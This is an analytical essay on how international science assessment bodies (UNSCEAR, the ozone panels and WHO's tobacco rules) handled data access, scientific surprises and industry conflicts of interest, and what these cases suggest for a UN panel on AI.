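The dispute over low doses returned after the 1986 accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. UNSCEAR attributed 28 early deaths among plant staff and emergency workers to acute radiation sickness, and it linked thousands of thyroid cancers to childhood exposure, largely through contaminated milk. It found no clear evidence of a wider rise in cancer among the public, but Greenpeace estimated in 2006 that the accident would eventually cause more than 90,000 cancer deaths.

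Much of the gap comes from multiplying a very small risk by a very large population. UNSCEAR declined to do this for Chernobyl because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. It had been bolder in 1958, when it tried to estimate the hazard from each source. India's delegate singled out that attempt as one of the most important parts of the report.

In 2011 the UN Information Service summarised UNSCEAR's later work on wildlife around Chernobyl. Mammals were the most sensitive animals, and changes in reproduction appeared at lower exposures than deaths. The committee saw no reason to change its 1996 conclusions about the dose rates below which harm to whole populations of animals or plants was unlikely.

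After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, UNSCEAR expected no discernible increase in cancer attributable to radiation, and it largely kept this view in an update ten years later. The campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War accused it of playing down the danger and relying too much on data from the Japanese authorities and the plant's operator.

The word "discernible" caused much of the trouble. If about 35,000 people in a population of 100,000 would get cancer anyway, chance alone typically moves that number by about 150 in either direction, so a hundred more people could get cancer without the increase being discernible in the statistics. UNSCEAR had made nearly the same point in 1958 as a reason for caution, but after Fukushima many people took it as reassurance.

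Specialists have been easier to convince than the public. The UK's Health Protection Agency (HPA, 2010) wrote that radiation protection professionals throughout the world accepted UNSCEAR's science and the ICRP's system of limits, but the same report also had to answer people who thought the risks were much higher. Keeping UNSCEAR out of rule-making has not settled that argument, perhaps because the dissenters object to who supplies the data and how scientists interpret it rather than to who writes the rules.

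### Staff and money

UNSCEAR now has 31 member states. Velasco and colleagues observe that rich countries long dominated it and that states outside the membership do not help shape its assessments. They cite its regular-budget funding as a source of stability, but the last two years have been very unstable.

OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors, describes a shortage of staff and money at UNSCEAR's small secretariat in Vienna, which the UN Environment Programme hosts. The secretariat had a regular budget of about $1.2 million in 2025, and four of its eight posts were vacant in March 2026. It had chosen people for two of those posts, but a UN-wide hiring freeze kept them from starting. In the meantime, it paid two key staff members from a trust fund of voluntary contributions until the money nearly ran out. The fund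 held $345,064 at the start of 2024 and $3,651 at the end of March 2026.

UNSCEAR postponed the annual session due in May 2026. Four of its evaluations have been delayed by up to two years, including one on cancers that follow radiotherapy. The auditors found that the Environment Programme had received and passed on the regular budget in full and on time. A guaranteed budget was therefore not enough, because the UN would not let the secretariat fill its posts.

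OIOS also reports that UNSCEAR complained in 2025 about the Environment Programme, which seemed to be moving from administrative support towards treating the committee's work as part of its own programme. The auditors recommended a written agreement on who does what, and the Environment Programme accepted. Even when an assessment body is well separated from regulators, the organisation that provides its administrative support can threaten its independence.

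### Measurements that outsiders could make

UNSCEAR's model worked as well as it did partly because no government could keep fallout secret. Bomb designs were secret, but the debris crossed borders, and a competent laboratory could measure it in rain, soil or milk. In the 1958 debate, Sweden's delegate reported recent Swedish readings from the upper atmosphere that were five times the previous maximum. India complained that most of the committee's data came from a few countries and that their figures for strontium disagreed. That was a weakness, but people could at least see the disagreement and collect more samples.

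Evidence on the effects of radiation was harder to check. Much of what scientists knew about how it affects people came from an American-funded commission's study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept a good deal of its other research secret.

It also helped that UNSCEAR had a narrow subject with common units, and that the ICRP and IAEA could turn its findings into limits. Both superpowers thought they had something to gain from a seat. The subject changed slowly enough for a late report to be useful, since strontium-90 takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity.

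The closest AI equivalent to a country testing its own milk is an outside researcher testing a public model or examining one released for download. But developers hold most of the other data, including usage records and results from unreleased models, and outside evaluators see only what the companies agree to show them. This matters most for rare harms, like those from low doses of radiation. If a chatbot made a few users in every 100,000 seriously unwell, outsiders would struggle to detect it, while the developer might find it in its own logs. The UN AI Panel also has no counterpart to the ICRP or IAEA to turn its findings into limits that most countries accept. Its mandate excludes military uses, whereas UNSCEAR was created because of weapons tests. And because the panel's members serve as individuals, agreement between experts from rival countries lacks even the loose backing that governments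 gave UNSCEAR by sending their own scientists.

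## Reacting to a scientific surprise: the ozone hole

Unlike UNSCEAR's scientists, who spent decades refining their estimates of a known danger, the scientists who assessed the ozone layer had to respond to a surprise. In 1985, British researchers reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. Another report that year used satellite data to argue that ozone was falling quickly over the whole planet. A special panel went back to the original measurements and established that the first report was right and the second was badly exaggerated.

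### Chemistry that the models left out

Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, are so unreactive that they survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule, and a second reaction frees the atom to destroy another, so a single atom can destroy thousands. Most chlorine soon ends up in compounds that do not destroy ozone. Over Antarctica, however, a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn these compounds into forms that sunlight can split. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine it releases destroys most of the ozone at some altitudes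 within weeks.

Models in the early 1980s covered reactions between gases and mostly ignored those on surfaces. In Brysse's interview *Neil Harris* (2009), Harris, an ozone researcher, recalls a near miss in the California laboratory of Sherwood Rowland, who with Mario Molina had warned about CFCs in 1974. A colleague there tried to measure how fast chlorine nitrate, one of the harmless compounds, reacts with water vapour, but could not get a consistent answer, and they assumed they had made a mistake. The reaction between the gases is very slow, and the same reaction on a surface had probably spoiled the measurement. Harris adds that surface chemistry was hard to study and that few atmospheric chemists knew much about polar clouds.

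### Two reports and a treaty

Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985. They had measured ozone from the ground with a Dobson instrument, which compares sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. NASA's satellites had also measured ozone over Antarctica, but the software that processed their data had set aside extremely low readings.

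The second report used data from two instruments on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite. It put the global ozone loss since 1979 at about 1 per cent a year for the total column (all the ozone above a point on the ground) and about 3 per cent a year near 50 kilometres. The worldwide network of Dobson stations showed a smaller decline.

In October 1986 NASA and four other bodies formed the Ozone Trends Panel to check carefully whether either claim was correct. The others were the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Federal Aviation Administration, and two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Robert Watson of NASA chaired the panel, which involved more than 100 scientists. No ozone treaty yet had its own assessment panels, so the agencies could just start.

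Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to cut CFC use by roughly half, while the panel was still working and research aircraft were still flying into the hole to find its cause. The panel's conclusions therefore had no influence on the original treaty, which negotiators had based largely on predictions of future damage. The panel could still influence the decision on whether deeper cuts were needed.

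### Going back to the measurements

As Watson explains in the *Introduction* to the panel's report, the panel reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data on ozone, covering both the total column and the vertical distribution. Most assessments review published papers. The panel applied one method of estimating errors to every dataset on the vertical distribution, so that no dataset could have a narrow error range simply because its team was optimistic. It also ran new model calculations to compare with the revised data.

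The ground stations came first, because their records were the longest and some were poor. Rumen Bojkov went through the station data and threw out bad readings. Walter Komhyr of NOAA had maintained the calibration of a standard Dobson instrument since 1963, long before the public worried about ozone. Other stations could be checked against it. Harris, then Rowland's doctoral student, did much of the trend analysis. He began with the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which starts in 1926. For each month of the year, he calculated the averages before and after 1970 and subtracted one from the other. For the North American stations, he spent a day copying monthly figures out of books by hand.

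This simple subtraction revealed a decline that more sophisticated studies had missed. Earlier analysts had looked for a single year-round trend, using a technique that gave winter months less weight because ozone varies more in winter, but the losses were largest in those months. Harris thinks the analysts should probably have found the decline earlier, although it was also getting clearer with each year of data.

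The panel then had to remove the effects of natural variation. Ozone rises and falls slightly with the sun's 11-year cycle and with winds over the equator that reverse about every 14 months. Over Antarctica, the weather has an even larger effect. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* describes the 2025 hole, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex. Comparing only those two years would wrongly suggest that the treaty was failing.

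The satellite problem emerged when scientists who knew different instruments argued with each other. Harris recalls that NASA's scientists came to the chapter team's first meeting believing their data were probably right. Komhyr was not good at explaining his work, but he explained enough to worry them. Richard McPeters of NASA went back to run careful tests. At a later meeting, Komhyr spent about an hour detailing his calibration while the others tried and failed to find a fault in it. McPeters also reported that a part on the satellite was not stable.

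The part was a diffuser plate, which reflected sunlight into the instruments for comparison with the ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. The plate darkened with use. If analysts underestimate the darkening, they blame the weaker reference signal on the detector and correct for a fault that isn't there. That correction makes the atmosphere appear to absorb less ultraviolet light and therefore to contain less ozone. Both satellite instruments used the same plate, so their agreement had never been independent confirmation.

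The panel couldn't work out the rate of darkening from the satellite data alone, so it adjusted the satellite readings to match Dobson measurements taken at nearly the same time and place. The corrected figures showed that ozone fell by 2 to 3 per cent from October 1978 to October 1985, compared with the roughly 7 per cent expected from a decline of 1 per cent a year. The sun had also weakened over those years, which, according to models, would by itself reduce ozone by 0.7 to 2 per cent.

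Temperature was another check, because ozone warms the upper stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. Between 45 and 55 kilometres, the air had cooled by about 1.7 °C since 1979. That fits an ozone loss of less than 10 per cent, but a loss of 3 per cent a year would have totalled about 20 per cent. The dedication in WMO's *Report of the International Ozone Trends Panel 1988* (1988) credits Stephen Fels, a panel member who had died, with much of the work on this discrepancy.

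### What the panel concluded

| Claim | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Ozone falling about 1 per cent a year worldwide since 1979 | Rejected as much too large |
| Ozone near 50 km falling about 3 per cent a year | Rejected as much too large |
| Large springtime loss over Antarctica | Confirmed: over 50 per cent of the column, and up to 95 per cent between 15 and 20 km |
| Long-term loss between 30 and 64° north | Found: 1.7 to 3.0 per cent a year-round average from 1969 to 1986, and 2.3 to 6.2 per cent in winter |

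The northern losses were smaller than the Antarctic ones, but they occurred over places where hundreds of millions of people lived. Models had predicted losses of only 0.8 to 2.0 per cent for northern winters. The panel wrote that CFCs and other gases might explain the northern losses "wholly, or in part". It was firmer about Antarctica, concluding that the weight of evidence strongly indicated that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible. It also admitted that the Dobson data could not establish any trend for the tropics or for the Southern Hemisphere outside Antarctica.

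Rejecting the satellite trends probably helped people believe the other findings. The panel could have kept the higher numbers to frighten governments, or used the broken plate to discredit ozone losses in general, but it did neither. NASA had flown the satellite and organised the panel, and its own staff found the fault. The team for the chapter on total ozone included Rowland, who had campaigned against CFCs, and Mack McFarland, a scientist at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer. Harris remembers McFarland as one of the best at asking questions that moved an argument forward. This doesn't prove that the conclusions were right, but a minister who couldn't follow the statistics could see that the panel had not favoured one side.

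Nobody measured how much trust the panel gained, so it has to be judged from what people did afterwards. In September 1988 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, cited the panel when he first called for cuts beyond the Montreal Protocol, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988). Scientists meeting in the Netherlands that October confirmed the northern losses, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, and a synthesis by UNEP (1989) extended the series to 1988 and again found a decline.

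### DuPont changes its mind

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if scientists showed that the chemicals endangered health. For years it maintained that scientists had not shown this. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the company stood by the promise but that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. *DU PONT*, a campaign group's history, presents the letter as part of a continuing effort to prevent effective controls. The panel announced its main findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

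Judging by those dates, the panel probably made a difference. DuPont had said publicly what kind of evidence would change its policy, and the panel then supplied it. One of the company's scientists had also sat through the meetings, which must have made the results hard for its managers to dismiss.

But the company also had commercial reasons. The Protocol had already limited future sales of CFCs, and American regulators might have gone further. DuPont was considered the leader in developing substitutes, and a total phase-out would create a large market for the more expensive chemicals it hoped to sell. The main substitutes were still at least five years away, however, and Japanese and other rivals were working on their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont gave no timetable at first. Makers of foam food packaging, by contrast,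 promised the following month to switch by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

Most plausibly, the treaty and the prospect of substitutes made the decision affordable, and the panel determined its timing. Without the panel, DuPont would probably still have left the market, but some years later. *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports a similar case, in which the company brought its deadlines forward by three to five years, to 1996 for CFCs, in response to UN findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected. Substitutes were also closer by then, so this case does not separate the influence of science from that of business any better than the first.

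### From a special panel to a routine

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to review its controls using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. In Helsinki in May 1989, the parties endorsed permanent panels to support these reviews. According to a United Nations account, this arrangement separates assessment from political decisions. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers atmospheric science.

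Its reports have usually preceded changes to the treaty. WMO and UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998) pairs the 1989 assessment with the tighter controls that parties agreed in London in 1990, and the 1991 assessment with those agreed in Copenhagen in 1992. For the 1998 edition, 124 scientists reviewed the second drafts by post. Then 73 people met for five days in Les Diablerets, Switzerland, where they settled the final changes and prepared the executive summary.

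The timetable that NOAA gives for the 2026 assessment shows how long the routine now takes:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Discussion paper circulates; organisers choose lead authors |
| January–February 2025 | Chapter teams form |
| April 2025 | Rough drafts due; lead authors meet in York |
| September–October 2025 | Outside experts review the first full drafts |
| January 2026 | Second drafts due |
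| April 2026 | Second outside review |
| 1 June 2026 | Journals must have accepted every paper that the report cites |
| 20–24 July 2026 | Panel meets in Geneva to settle the executive summary |
| September 2026 | Executive summary goes to the Ozone Secretariat |
| 31 December 2026 | Full report due |

The 55-page executive summary is out, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report should follow at the end of the year, nearly two years after the chapter teams were formed. The Ozone Trends Panel reached its main findings in about 17 months, even though it was redoing much of the underlying research. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) notes that the assessment panel's co-chairs can take new scientific issues to the parties' meetings, so they do not have to wait for a full report when something urgent turns up.

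The rule about accepted papers would have excluded some of the most important work in the 1988 report. Harris says his analysis appeared only in the panel's report and his thesis, never in a journal, and would never get into an assessment now. He regrets part of this change. Journal referees usually check whether a paper's reasoning holds up, but teams writing assessment chapters also have to check whether its result fits everything else scientists know, so he thinks the teams can be tougher. He also worries that heavier procedures drive away university researchers, who get no pay or teaching relief for the work, and leave more of it to scientists at government agencies.

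Harris has a point, but the rule makes more sense in an ordinary year than it would have in 1986. If an assessment team publishes its own new analysis, the same people produce the evidence and judge it. That was easier to accept in 1986, when the team included rivals with a reason to look for mistakes and the question was too urgent to wait for journals. A separate panel for genuine surprises would let routine assessments keep the strict rule.

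For AI, the nearest equivalent to the Trends Panel's work would be a team that collected the original records of disputed safety tests from several companies and rescored them all by one method. It might find shared faults like that of the diffuser plate, since two tests that rely on the same automated grader can agree and both be wrong. The UN AI Panel's mandate is to assess existing research, so someone else might have to do the scoring, and companies would have to hand over the records. A longer-term obstacle is that AI has nothing like the Arosa series. Developers retire models, and researchers abandon tests once new models score close to the maximum, so researchers often can't repeat an old measurement with a better method.

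### CFC-11 and the feedstock exemption

Ozone scientists have been surprised again since the treaty came into force, but by what industry was doing rather than by how the atmosphere works. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The amount in the atmosphere was still falling, but more slowly than it should have been. Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, and by 2019 most of the rise had gone.

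The other surprise came from a legal use. Chemical companies use some ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, which they turn into other products such as plastics. The Protocol exempts this use on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical emissions at 3.6 per cent of production, about seven times the assumed rate, and finds that production has been growing. It projects that, if nothing changes, the extra emissions will delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, with a range of 6 to 11.

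This was less sudden than the Antarctic hole. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 assessment had already found that companies were releasing more of some feedstock chemicals than expected. The parties still postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

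The parties are now dealing with another mismatch, between the amount of HFC-23 in the atmosphere and what countries report. HFC-23 is a very strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of chemical manufacturing. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

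They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, mostly in the global South. Meanwhile, the existing network is shrinking, and WMO has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). Coverage also matters for enforcement, because a few remote stations can show that someone is emitting a banned gas, but finding the country responsible usually takes instruments downwind of the source.

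## Admitting or excluding industry experts: ozone technology and tobacco

Rowland, who campaigned against CFCs, and McFarland, a DuPont scientist, worked on the same chapter for the Ozone Trends Panel, and an outsider might have questioned the fairness of either. Almost every assessment body allows contributors to hold strong views, as Rowland did, but bodies disagree about whether someone with a conflict of interest, like McFarland, should help write an assessment at all.

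In 2012, the Montreal Protocol's parties adopted an unusually careful definition of conflict of interest in *Decision XXIV/8*. An expert has a conflict if a reasonable person would think that a current interest of the expert, or of the expert's partner or dependants, significantly impairs the expert's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. An interest that only appears to do so also counts. The test concerns an expert's circumstances, so McFarland would have had a conflict however fair he was. Bias is a tendency to favour one side, whatever its cause. A view is a conclusion about the question, which someone may have reached through years of honest work. The parties decided that a strong opinion, "sometimes referred to as bias", does not create a conflict. They expected their experts to have different perspectives and wanted these balanced as far as possible.

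If strong opinions disqualified people, companies could get rid of their best-informed critics by pointing out that the critics had reached a conclusion. In 2023 a group of 35 scientists urged the UN to avoid this mistake in its new panel on chemicals and waste, according to *Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023). They wanted strict rules on competing financial and political interests, but didn't want these confused with legitimate interests or biases.

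The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of conflict of interest or bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its authors are.

### Engineers on the ozone technology panel

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) advises the Montreal Protocol's parties on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, including whether they work and what they cost. The parties formed it in 1990 by merging two panels they had endorsed the year before. Five technical options committees do most of the detailed work, according to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. They cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide (a pesticide gas), medical uses and chemicals, and refrigeration and air conditioning. Each committee has about 20 members, and its co-chairs also sit on the main panel,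 which has roughly 18 to 22 members.

Governments nominate the main panel's members, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. Members may not currently represent a government or take instructions from whoever nominated or employs them. They write their reports by consensus and include any minority views. They can present technical and economic information but cannot recommend policy. Observers cannot attend the panel's meetings, but anyone can ask to present information.

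None of these rules keeps company employees out. Instead, members must declare their interests every year, report any material change within 30 days, and name whoever pays for their participation. The declarations are public. Those for 2025 on UNEP's *TEAP Members* page cover 22 people, including these five:

| Role | Employer or client | Who pays for the member's participation |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chair, medical uses and chemicals | AGC, a Japanese manufacturer of HCFCs, HFCs and other fluorinated gases | AGC |
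| Co-chair, fire suppression | Collins Aerospace, which makes fire-suppression systems for aircraft | Collins Aerospace and sometimes the UK government |
| Co-chair, foams | Trane Technologies, which makes air conditioners | Trane Technologies |
| Co-chair, fire suppression | Jensen Hughes, a consultancy in which the member owns shares | The US government and an industry coalition |
| Co-chair, refrigeration | The member's own consultancy, whose clients include the chemical company Chemours | Two industry associations (travel only) |

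Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business in 2015, also contributed to the industry coalition in the table. Most of the other members are academics, independent consultants or government specialists.

A member with a conflict of interest can sometimes stay on the panel. The panel can exclude the member from all work on a topic, or let the member join the discussion but not the decision. If consultation fails, the other panel members can make the member step aside only by a three-quarters vote. Three government delegates who hold offices in the treaty's meetings can advise on such cases.

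Members may refuse to disclose confidential commercial information, but they must then declare that they are withholding something and stay out of every discussion and decision on related topics.

The rules have weaknesses. A pending job application counts as an interest, but the hope of a later job in the industry does not, even though this is one of the more common worries about expert advisers. The panel's members decide contested cases, and they may be reluctant to vote against a longtime colleague. It is also unclear how closely anyone checks the declarations, since two of those for 2025 still contain the template's instruction to "describe your activity".

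### Why competitors shared what they knew

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, which made it less risky to ask chemical company engineers whether the world could do without their employers' products. After that, an expert who understated how well the substitutes worked could delay the end of the CFC market but not prevent it. Companies with substitutes to sell stood to gain by showing governments that their products worked.

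Firms that used CFCs but didn't make them had even less reason to defend them. Electronics manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with the solvent CFC-113 and were happy to use something else if it got the boards clean. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, stopped using the solvent in the early 1990s and joined other companies, including competitors, in sharing methods for replacing it.

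Engineers from rival companies also checked each other's claims, which few government officials knew enough to do. If one engineer called a substitute cheap and safe, another whose company sold something else could point out that it corroded metal or caught fire.

In *Importance of the Teap in Technology Cooperation*, Rand and Singh (1998) attribute the panel's success in spreading new technology to its choice of experts, their "professional growth" through the work, its technical and geographical diversity, and support from many organisations. Professional growth may explain why busy engineers kept coming, since they could learn how other firms had solved the same problems. It is hard to tell how much the panel contributed to the phase-out, because regulations and rising CFC prices were also pushing companies away from CFCs.

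Competition between companies does not guard against interests they all share. In the early 1990s the big chemical producers promoted HCFCs and HFCs as refrigerants. They had little to gain from hydrocarbons such as isobutane, which are cheap and which no company could monopolise. Greenpeace and an East German factory brought a hydrocarbon refrigerator to market in 1993 despite industry warnings about fire, and such refrigerators are now standard in much of the world. A committee made up only of fluorochemical producers could easily have dismissed hydrocarbons. The 2012 rules should make this less likely because they require expertise in the different alternatives.

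The same problem arises today with feedstocks, whose leakage the parties had badly underestimated. The committee on medical uses and chemicals reports on them. All producers benefit from a low leakage estimate, so competition gives them no reason to challenge one. There is no evidence that the committee's industry members hid anything.

### Methyl bromide

The panel's most difficult disputes were about methyl bromide, which growers inject into soil to kill pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Rich countries had to end most uses by 2005 but could ask for "critical use" exemptions. To get one, a government had to show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The methyl bromide committee reviewed each request.

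Judging these requests was harder than comparing solvents. Whether an alternative is economically feasible for a California strawberry farm depends on yields, rents and local pests, and growers know far more about these than outsiders do. The growers wanted to keep the gas, and unlike the chemical companies, they had no substitute to sell. For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of what it had used in 1991. The parties needed an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to deal with the first round of requests, and they rewrote the committee's working procedures later that year. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the exemptions put growers' profits ahead of precaution.

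The process improved after that. The committee often recommended less than governments had asked for, and the American exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016, its last year. It still ended more than a decade late. The committee depended heavily on evidence from the applicants, and would have done so whoever its members were. Its current co-chairs have both spent years working on alternatives to methyl bromide, so any bias they have probably favours ending its use.

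### Tobacco companies and the World Health Organization

Lawsuits in the United States during the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Gro Harlem Brundtland, by then head of WHO, asked four outside experts to search them for evidence of attempts to influence the organisation. Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, led the inquiry, and its members included David Kessler, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration.

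WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) concluded that tobacco companies had deliberately tried for many years to subvert WHO's work on smoking. Very senior executives did some of the planning. *Time* described a late 1988 meeting of executives that produced the Boca Raton Action Plan.

Most of the methods were indirect. Companies paid WHO consultants for information or services, hired former WHO officials and promised jobs to current ones. They secretly funded speakers at WHO conferences and held scientific symposia while concealing their role. They pressed other UN agencies, including the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Bank, to resist tobacco control, and tried to convince developing countries that tobacco control was a concern for rich countries. One chapter follows an outside expert who had financial ties to the companies and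 took part in a strategy to redirect WHO's attention away from tobacco. In *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* (2001), the BMJ reported a further allegation that the industry had helped finance a symposium on smoking through the International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific body with funding from food and drink companies.

Philip Morris and British American Tobacco denied the inquiry's accusations and said it had misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*. The inquiry was limited because WHO had commissioned an investigation into its own opponents, and the experts searched only part of an enormous archive. They thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had done significant harm, but they could not say how many deaths it had caused. The companies' private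 papers are very good evidence of their aims but weaker evidence of how often they succeeded.

Hardly any of these methods required a declared company employee to sit on an expert committee, so a ban on employees would not have stopped most of them. Requiring consultants to name their clients, with some penalty for lying, might have exposed several.

### The second-hand smoke study

The best-documented campaign targeted a study by IARC, WHO's cancer agency, on whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. The study compared 650 people with lung cancer to 1,542 people without it in seven European countries. None of the participants had smoked more than 400 cigarettes in their lives.

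The estimated risk was 16 per cent higher for people whose spouses smoked (95 per cent confidence interval from 7 per cent lower to 44 per cent higher) and 17 per cent higher for people exposed at work (from 6 per cent lower to 45 per cent higher). Both intervals include zero, so neither result was statistically significant. California Healthline's *BIG TOBACCO* attributes this to a shortage of participants. But both intervals also include an increase of about a quarter, roughly what researchers had found by combining earlier studies. The results pointed weakly in the same direction as that work, but the study was too small to settle the matter alone.

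In March 1998, months before the passive smoking study appeared in a journal, the British press reported that WHO had suppressed it because it showed no risk. WHO and IARC called this interpretation "false and misleading", but it spread anyway. In Bangladesh, BAT sent the press article to a newspaper that refused cigarette advertisements, according to The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*.

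Philip Morris had been preparing for years to oppose IARC's study of second-hand smoke. A 1993 company memo set out aims that included delaying the study or its release, influencing the wording of its conclusions and limiting its effect on policy. Ong and Glantz (2000), in *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancerʹs second-hand smoke*, used the company's documents to reconstruct the plan, which combined counter-research, efforts to influence the media and lobbying of governments. IARC's study cost about $2 million over ten years, and Philip Morris planned to spend as much in one year opposing it.

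In its press campaign, the industry correctly reported that the result was not statistically significant, but presented this as evidence that there was no risk. Most newspaper readers would not notice the difference between the two claims.

According to the European Environment Agency, lawyers and executives, rather than scientists, controlled the design, conduct and dissemination of the tobacco industry's research. Even an honest scientist at a tobacco company could have done little about this, so a committee that gave such a scientist a seat would have had little assurance that anything they brought to it was reliable.

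### Article 5.3

WHO's member states responded with the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005. Under Article 5.3, governments must protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines based on the principle that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

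The guidelines cover much more than expert committees. They advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry. Governments should also keep the industry's employees, and anyone else who works to further its interests, off bodies that set tobacco or health policy. But the guidelines advise governments to require companies to report on matters such as production, marketing and lobbying, so officials can get the industry's information without appointing its representatives.

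Compliance is patchy. The Philippines restricted officials' contact with the industry in 2010, even though one of its laws gave the industry a place on the government's tobacco committee. Campaign groups compile the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which covered 90 countries in 2023 and found that more had deteriorated than improved. These groups want stricter rules, so they may score countries harshly. Thirteen years after the inquiry, Zeltner himself thought that little had changed (Ngo 2013, *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO*). A legal settlement in 1998 closed three of the industry's research bodies, but *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* examines the substantial later involvement of BAT and Philip Morris International in scientific events.

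The effect on health is even harder to establish. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2019 that they found no evidence that global cigarette consumption fell faster after governments adopted the convention. But they were testing the whole treaty, and Article 5.3 is only one part of it. Comparing countries that apply the article with countries that ignore it would not isolate its effect much better, because governments that shut the industry out probably also tax cigarettes more and ban more advertising. The best argument for exclusion is still what the companies did when they had access.

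### Testing the case for exclusion on AI developers

The case for excluding the tobacco industry has three premises: its product harms people who use it as intended, no policy can serve both the industry and public health, and governments can find the expertise they need elsewhere.

Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, and there is no safe way to smoke. Most uses of AI are nothing like that, and many are plainly beneficial. But some researchers think that AI much more capable than people would be dangerous even in the hands of a developer with good intentions. If they are right, the premise holds for the most ambitious part of the industry. Even then, industries whose products do harm in normal use have not always been excluded. Burning oil warms the climate, yet representatives of fossil fuel companies have co-authored major IPCC reports. The 35 scientists who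 wrote about the UN chemicals panel regard their involvement as a mistake to avoid.

Whether the interests can be reconciled depends on the question the panel asks. If it asks which of several methods best stops a model from helping with a crime, AI developers are in much the same position as the companies that sold CFC substitutes. They can adopt whatever works, and their rivals have a reason to expose weak claims. If the panel asks whether a model is too dangerous to release, or whether the whole industry should slow down, the developers look more like tobacco companies, because the answer could cost all of them a great deal of money. Unlike tobacco companies, though, AI developers can also benefit from an alarming finding. Calling a model dangerously capable advertises its capability, so a panel can't assume it knows which way a developer's conflict of interest will bias its views.

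Tobacco assessments needed less industry expertise than ozone assessments did. Epidemiologists at universities and public agencies established that smoking causes cancer without help from cigarette engineers. In the ozone case, many of the people who knew how to clean a circuit board without CFC-113 worked for companies. AI is somewhere in between. Many people at universities, government institutes and non-profit evaluators understand how models work, but developers have most of the experience of training the largest models.

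Appointing developers' employees to a panel is a poor way to get the developers' confidential data. An employee can explain how developers usually run safety tests but often cannot reveal confidential results. If an AI panel copied the ozone rules, an employee who could not reveal such results would have to leave the discussion, and the panel would lose inside knowledge on the topics where it most wanted it. The panel would do better to ask the company for the records or rely on a regulator with the power to demand them.

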